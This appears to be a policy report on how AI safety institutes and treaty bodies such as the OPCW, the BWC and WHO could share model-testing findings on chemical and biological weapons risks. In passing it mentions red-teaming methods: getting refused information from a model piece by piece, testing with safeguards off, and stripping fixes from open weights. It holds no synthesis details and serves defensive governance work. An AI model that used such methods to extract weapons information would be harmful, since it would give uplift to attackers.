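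## How could safety institutes and treaty bodies work together?

AI safety institutes can test models before public release, while the OPCW knows how people make, hide and detect chemical weapons. No institute appears to have signed a formal agreement, held a joint exercise or exchanged staff with the OPCW. Most of the useful forms of cooperation would not need a new treaty, and some would only need two departments of the same government to talk to each other.

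### The contact so far

In September 2025, a subgroup of the OPCW's advisory working group on AI discussed how to monitor generative models for misuse, such as attempts to generate scheduled chemicals. According to the meeting summary, which the OPCW published that December, the subgroup thought this monitoring should align with the work of "emerging global AI safety institutes". It also discussed whether the institutes' practices could help set limits on high-risk models under the CWC.

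None of the working group's 16 recommendations in March 2026 mentions an institute. The closest is to strengthen the OPCW's ties with outside organisations, possibly including those that work on AI safety. However, the OPCW report cites the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, which the American institute wrote, as its source for the warning sign about anonymous access. The draft is public, so the group could have used it without contacting the institute. The group also heard from 13 invited experts, so there may be more informal contact than the formal record shows.

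There is little sign of contact on the biological side either. When UNIDIR and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit held two events on science and technology in August 2026, speakers presented tools from the World Health Organization (WHO), RAND and IBBIS, the DNA-screening non-profit. UNIDIR's account doesn't mention any safety institute. The clearest known contact was in February 2026, when a specialist from the EU AI Office spoke at a briefing for BWC members. A small arrangement between an institute and WHO is harder to rule out, because WHO works with governments on AI in many areas of health.

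Institutes and treaty bodies have both signed agreements with other partners. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, the American and British institutes promised in April 2024 to attack models together and share test data. Singapore and Canada later made their own agreements with Britain. The OPCW signed a memorandum with the European Union in February 2024.

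Part of the explanation may be that different ministries handle AI and chemical weapons. In Britain, UK AISI belongs to the technology department, while the National Authority for chemical weapons is in the energy department. At the OPCW's November 2026 conference, Britain said that the organisation must anticipate the effects of AI "rather than react to them", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain did not mention UK AISI, which could help the OPCW anticipate those effects.

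### What each side lacks

An institute can find out what information a model can provide, but it has no standing outside its own country. UK AISI has about 100 employees, including former weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story in The Indian Express. It has got AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons. If it wanted laboratories in Brazil or India to prepare for what it had found, it would have to ask the Foreign Office to approach those governments.

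The OPCW already deals with both governments. It has a network of laboratories, rules for handling secrets and inspectors who have investigated real chemical attacks. But it cannot make a company show it test results. Sofi wants to correct this with formal channels between developers and the organisation. The BWC's support unit can convene 190 states but has no laboratories or investigators. WHO can reach hospitals and health ministries, but it is not responsible for deciding whether someone has made a weapon.

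The two sides also have very different amounts of money. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the OPCW's annual budget, and the OPCW is missing a quarter of that budget. So for now, the institutes or their governments would have to pay for almost any joint work.

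### Briefings and exchanges of staff

The easiest step is for each side to explain its work to the other. Institute staff could show OPCW inspectors how users can get information from a model in pieces when it refuses to give it all at once, and inspectors could explain which steps in making a weapon people usually fail at. The institute's ministry and the OPCW's Director-General could agree to this without a vote by member states. It would take a few days of staff time, plus some travel unless they met online.

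The International Atomic Energy Agency did something similar in January 2025, when it brought more than 300 of its staff together with 30 outside experts to discuss AI in nuclear verification. One of its officials briefed the OPCW's working group that September. Safety institutes and treaty bodies could also use existing meetings. Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, spoke at a London conference on destroying chemical weapons in October 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. The programme covered the use of AI in chemical analysis, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's copy of the announcement. The organisers could, at little cost, add a session on testing models.

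The US agency NIST has invited any organisation with relevant technical skills to apply to its AI Consortium, which includes a task group on chemical and biological security. Members must sign a research agreement with NIST. It is unclear whether an international body could sign one, but an American laboratory that works for the OPCW probably could.

An overly dramatic briefing can mislead people. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a White House office building. The tubes contained ingredients for an agent that could cause a pandemic, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The display got officials' attention and showed that a determined expert could obtain the ingredients. It could not show whether a novice could assemble them, and most participants in Active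 Site's later trial failed at that step in a harmless version of the task. Briefers should say which of these steps they have tested.

Diplomats also need a different kind of briefing than scientists do. Speakers at UNIDIR's August events thought that scientific advice has an effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats. Benchmark scores from an institute would probably accomplish little in The Hague or Geneva, but a two-page explanation of what a novice can do now that they could not do last year might change what governments ask of their laboratories.

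Seconding an expert for a year would achieve more than a briefing. A model tester at the OPCW could help its staff judge suppliers' claims about AI, and an OPCW chemist at an institute could help design tests. The institute and the Director-General would have to agree, and the institute would have to keep paying the salary. Britain and Australia already allow for staff exchanges between their institutes under a May 2026 memorandum, described in ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*.

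An exchange with the OPCW would be more delicate because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government. Some member states would suspect that a secondee paid by Britain was reporting to the British government. Secretariat staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, so a secondee could not take confidential declarations back to Britain. The OPCW could also keep secondees away from inspection files and accept a Chinese secondee at the same time as a British one.

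Suitable people will be hard to find because the institutes and the OPCW recruit from the same small group as AI companies. Sofi notes that Anthropic has advertised for a policy manager with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives.

### A chemical test that laboratories have checked

Public testing has concentrated on biology. The OPCW's Designated Laboratories could help fill the gap by writing or checking chemistry questions for the institutes. Because these are national laboratories, an institute would not need the OPCW's permission to ask them for help. Britain, France, Singapore and the United States each have both a Designated Laboratory and an institute in the Network, so a first version could be a domestic project. It would take a few chemists some weeks.

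The OPCW tests laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it knows and checking whether they identify the chemicals correctly. An institute could use the same method to test how well laboratories mark a model's answers. It could mix in answers it knows to be right or wrong and ask two laboratories to mark the whole set separately. If the laboratories often disagreed or missed the planted errors, the institute would know not to rely on the model's score.

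These chemists are experts in identifying substances, which is a different skill from making them in a makeshift workshop. They could say whether an answer was correct, but the institute would need other evidence, such as an uplift study, to judge how much the answer would help an amateur. The questions themselves would also be dangerous, because together they would show which details matter. The safest arrangement would be for each laboratory to keep its questions on its own computers and give other governments only the scores and the method.

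Toxins would suit a joint test because both treaties cover them. In October 2026 Britain supported a plan for the OPCW to set up a network of laboratories to analyse toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The OPCW's Executive Council has since backed the plan unanimously. Once the network exists, its members could review questions about toxins for the institutes, and both the OPCW and the BWC's support unit could use the results.

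The BWC has no comparable network for microbes, though Britain is creating a possible partner. The AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit announced in October 2026, will first work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments, according to *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government text published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It is due to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on these companies would make it a poor judge of their models, but it could still help WHO and BWC members prepare for dangers that a safety institute had found.

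### Common indicators and warnings

The institutes could test the OPCW working group's list of misuse signs before anyone relied on it. Their staff would pose as attackers on a chemical design platform while real chemists did ordinary work on it, and they would count how many people in each group the signs flagged. The vendor and the monitored chemists would have to agree.

This would cost more than a workshop, but it would produce an estimate of the false-alarm rate, which a meeting of experts cannot provide. Governments might then agree only on the vaguest indicators, because each would want to protect its own industry. The OPCW could keep the exact thresholds from attackers by sharing them only with vendors and National Authorities.

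Warnings about particular dangers would require a more reliable channel. An institute could tell its own country's National Authority, which could pass the warning to the OPCW or to its counterpart abroad. The government would have to consent each time, and so would the developer if the warning included its confidential information. The main expense would be trained staff on call at all hours. Many National Authorities are small offices that deal mainly with industry declarations, and they would need help to understand a warning about a model.

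In some countries, even the domestic part of this channel may be missing. The State Department, which serves as the American National Authority, is not on NIST's list of members of CAISI's weapons-testing taskforce. The experts who contributed to INHR's 2025 recommendations saw a similar gap in biology and proposed that each country name one institution to connect its security agencies, health authorities and AI institutes. They also wanted governments to exchange information about biological threats involving AI on a permanent basis.

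The sender should start by reporting only dangers found in models, because a false report about a model would only waste some experts' time. It should leave suspicious users to the police, at least until the channel has worked for a few years.

### Exercises and a standing agreement

A joint exercise would show where such a channel fails. Officials from an institute, several National Authorities, the OPCW and WHO could spend two days around a table working through an invented finding. This would cost less than the exercises the OPCW already runs for chemical emergencies. Britain announced in November that it would give about £100,000 to the next one in Africa.

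The Director-General and the participating governments would have to consent, and the OPCW would have to lift its pause on operational activities or let someone else host. The organisers should invent a chemical with no real counterpart, so that a leaked script would be harmless. But participants would still see which governments respond slowly, and some participants might be rivals of those governments.

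A standing agreement would be the hardest step, mainly because so many governments would be involved. Under Article VIII of the CWC, the Executive Council can make agreements with states on the organisation's behalf only after the Conference of the States Parties has approved them. One determined member could delay that approval for years. The Secretariat and an institute might avoid this problem by signing a legally non-binding memorandum, as institutes do with each other. For example, the British and Australian institutes will share information on advanced models' abilities, good testing practice and research findings under a memorandum of May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

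The European Union may already have a suitable agreement. When it signed a memorandum with the OPCW in 2024 (OPCW, 2024), the two promised more coordination and a greater "exchange of views and information", according to *Chemical weapons*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That wording is broad enough for the EU AI Office to brief the OPCW on its chemical tests. The AI Office can also demand information from developers, though the AI Act's confidentiality rules would restrict what it could pass on.

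The best argument for an agreement between safety institutes and treaty bodies, even though it might prove only symbolic, is that it settles questions of secrecy, cost and authority before an emergency. The United Nations, for example, agreed terms with WHO in 2011 and with the OPCW in 2012 for investigating alleged attacks. When it had to investigate chemical weapons use in Syria in 2013, it could quickly form a team with experts from both.

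### An invented case

Suppose UK AISI is testing an American company's new model three weeks before its release. With the safeguards off, the model gives detailed and mostly correct help with making a toxic chemical that isn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. It also corrects mistakes the testers planted in their questions. The case is invented, but the offices and treaty rules in it are real.

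The institute would first ask chemists at a British defence laboratory to check the answers on paper, because a wrong answer, however confident, would not justify alarming anyone. It would then be wise to split the finding into two files, one describing the model, including the questions and its answers, and the other describing the chemical, including its properties and main ingredients. The company needs the first file to fix its product. The OPCW needs only part of the second and does not need to know which model was involved.

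| Recipient | What Britain might tell it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The questions and the model's answers | Retrain the model, add filters or delay the release |
| British police and health agencies | Ingredients to watch for, symptoms and treatment | Follow up suspicious purchases and prepare hospitals |
| CAISI and other trusted institutes | The type of test and the broad area of chemistry | Test other models in the same way |
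| The OPCW's Secretariat | The chemical's identity and properties, but no way of making it | Advise inspectors and help laboratories prepare to identify it |
| WHO | Symptoms and treatment, if there are signs of real use | Alert hospitals and poison centres abroad |
| All CWC members | That models may help with some unlisted chemicals | Review their own controls and ask for training |

The developer would receive the fullest account of the model's behaviour, under the confidentiality terms of its agreement with the institute. It should not receive the defence laboratory's corrections, because they would turn a mostly right answer into a completely right one. Neither Britain nor CAISI could make the company delay the release, but CAISI could repeat the test and add the influence of the company's own government.

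Inside Britain, the institute would inform the security agencies and the National Authority. British secrecy laws would bind the officials, and each office would receive only what it needed. A hospital doctor, for example, can treat a poisoned patient without knowing how the poison was made. The National Authority could quietly ask chemical suppliers to watch for unusual orders of certain ingredients, but it would have to include some harmless ingredients in the list so that it did not reveal which ones mattered.

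Britain's delegation in The Hague could then approach the OPCW. Article VIII of the CWC allows the Secretariat to give member states technical help, including the "evaluation of scheduled and unscheduled chemicals". A state that supplies information can mark it as confidential under the treaty's rules, and the OPCW has three levels of confidentiality: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Britain would choose the highest and ask the Director-General to limit access to a few named specialists.

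These specialists could check whether the OPCW already knew of the chemical, whether inspectors' masks and detectors would work against it, and which laboratories had the right reference data. They would have no power to question the company. They should also have no duty to tell the Executive Council, because the Secretariat must report doubts about states' compliance with the treaty, whereas this finding concerns a company's product.

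The secret would be much harder to keep if Britain proposed adding the chemical to a schedule. The Director-General must send every such proposal, with its supporting information, to all member states. The Novichok listing took effect about 20 months after it was first proposed, so governments that wanted to misuse the information would have plenty of time. Britain could propose a family of chemicals to hide the one that mattered, but a broad listing might burden companies that use harmless chemicals in the same family. Britain would probably wait to propose a listing until laboratories and hospitals were ready.

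How much detail a warning should give also depends on how the company plans to release the model. If the model will run only on the company's servers and the repair works, few people outside need to know anything. If the company plans to publish the weights, users will be able to remove any repair, so Britain should give selected governments a fairly detailed warning before the release, while almost nobody can ask the model about the chemical. After the release, a warning that named the chemical would also tell attackers what to ask for.

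Britain could still use the OPCW if the model had helped with a toxin, but not if it had helped with a virus. The BWC's support unit has no comparable system for handling secrets and no experts to evaluate the finding. WHO could help countries prepare to detect and treat the disease, but the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to tell WHO about certain outbreaks and other health emergencies, do not apply to the results of a model test. Britain would have to warn other governments one by one, and would probably start with its allies. The science mechanism under negotiation in Geneva would not change this, because its designers intend it to give general advice.

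### Few members on one side, almost all states on the other

The Network's ten members include the European Union, so they represent 35 countries. That leaves 158 CWC members and 155 BWC members unrepresented. If the Network dealt with the treaty bodies as a group, many of these states would see it as a club of mostly rich countries gaining influence over treaties that belong to all their members.

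The treaty bodies can reduce this problem by also working with groups outside the Network. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records that China helped organise the four-day workshop in Shanghai in June 2025, and researchers in the city have tested models for chemical and biological dangers. The OPCW could invite these researchers to the same briefings as British and American testers and open those briefings to every member. Detailed findings would still go to only a few governments, but all 193 members would learn how the testers reach their findings.

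### Hostile members and classified findings

Some treaty members are the states that other members fear most. In November, Britain told the OPCW conference that Russia, a full member, was the gravest threat to the CWC. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with a car parked next door to the OPCW that held equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A British official could reasonably question whether an institute should send the OPCW anything sensitive.

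Safety institutes and treaty bodies should share very little with each other, and only information that would do limited damage if an adversary stole it. They could share a chemical's spectrum, for example, but not a way of making it. The same principle deals with most information hazards. For material that outsiders need to examine, the OPCW could adopt tiered access like that used by IBBIS for its data on DNA screening. A state with an advanced weapons programme may already have the information an AI model could provide, so the main concern is usually a leak to people with fewer resources.

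Officials may be unable to share even a harmless conclusion from classified findings if it would reveal a secret source. Intelligence agencies often handle this with a "tear line" in a document. They put the sensitive details above the line and write a version below it that they can detach and give to others. An institute could do the same, for example by telling the OPCW which chemical deserves attention without explaining how its government knows.

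A treaty body that received a warning from a safety institute might have to trust a claim it could not fully check. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger and found they were forgeries. It could do so because it had its own experts and was free to reject evidence from a powerful member. The OPCW could check the chemistry in an institute's warning in the same way, but it could check the claim about the AI model only if the institute gave a second group of testers access.

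### Company secrets and narrow mandates

Developers may fear that a treaty body will leak their secrets or damage their reputation. Leaving out the model's name helps, but so few companies make the most capable models that readers might guess which one is involved. A better protection would be a clause in every access agreement that let the institute share facts about a dangerous chemical or organism, but not about the model, without asking the company again. Companies have little commercial reason to keep such facts secret. If a company refused the clause, the institute would at least learn of the refusal before an emergency.

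The institutes and treaty bodies also have limited mandates. The OPCW accepts that it has no authority to govern the misuse of AI, and a member state could object if OPCW staff began to assess AI companies. Cooperation would be easier to defend if the OPCW dealt only with chemicals and the institutes only with models. CAISI's position is more awkward because it has a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so its managers may hesitate to help an international body even with a purely technical question. A request from the State Department would help protect them from political criticism.

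### Suspicion about access to technology

Developing countries that object to the Australia Group's export controls may also distrust this cooperation. A warning from an institute could lead a government to refuse an export licence, or a company to stop serving all of a country's universities. Keeping dangerous information secret would also make a dishonest refusal hard to expose.

The OPCW working group's plan to pair countries strong in AI with less experienced ones offers a partial answer. Institutes could take part by teaching laboratories in the less experienced countries to test models themselves. A laboratory in Nairobi or Brasília could then repeat a test on an open-weight model instead of relying on the result from an institute in London, at least where the test questions could safely be shared with its government.

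Governments could also promise not to use warnings from this channel as grounds for refusing peaceful trade unless they had separate evidence about the buyer. The promise would be hard to enforce, since a warning could still influence an official who had read it. A member that believed others were breaking the promise could raise the matter at the OPCW, where the countries that make these complaints have a vote.
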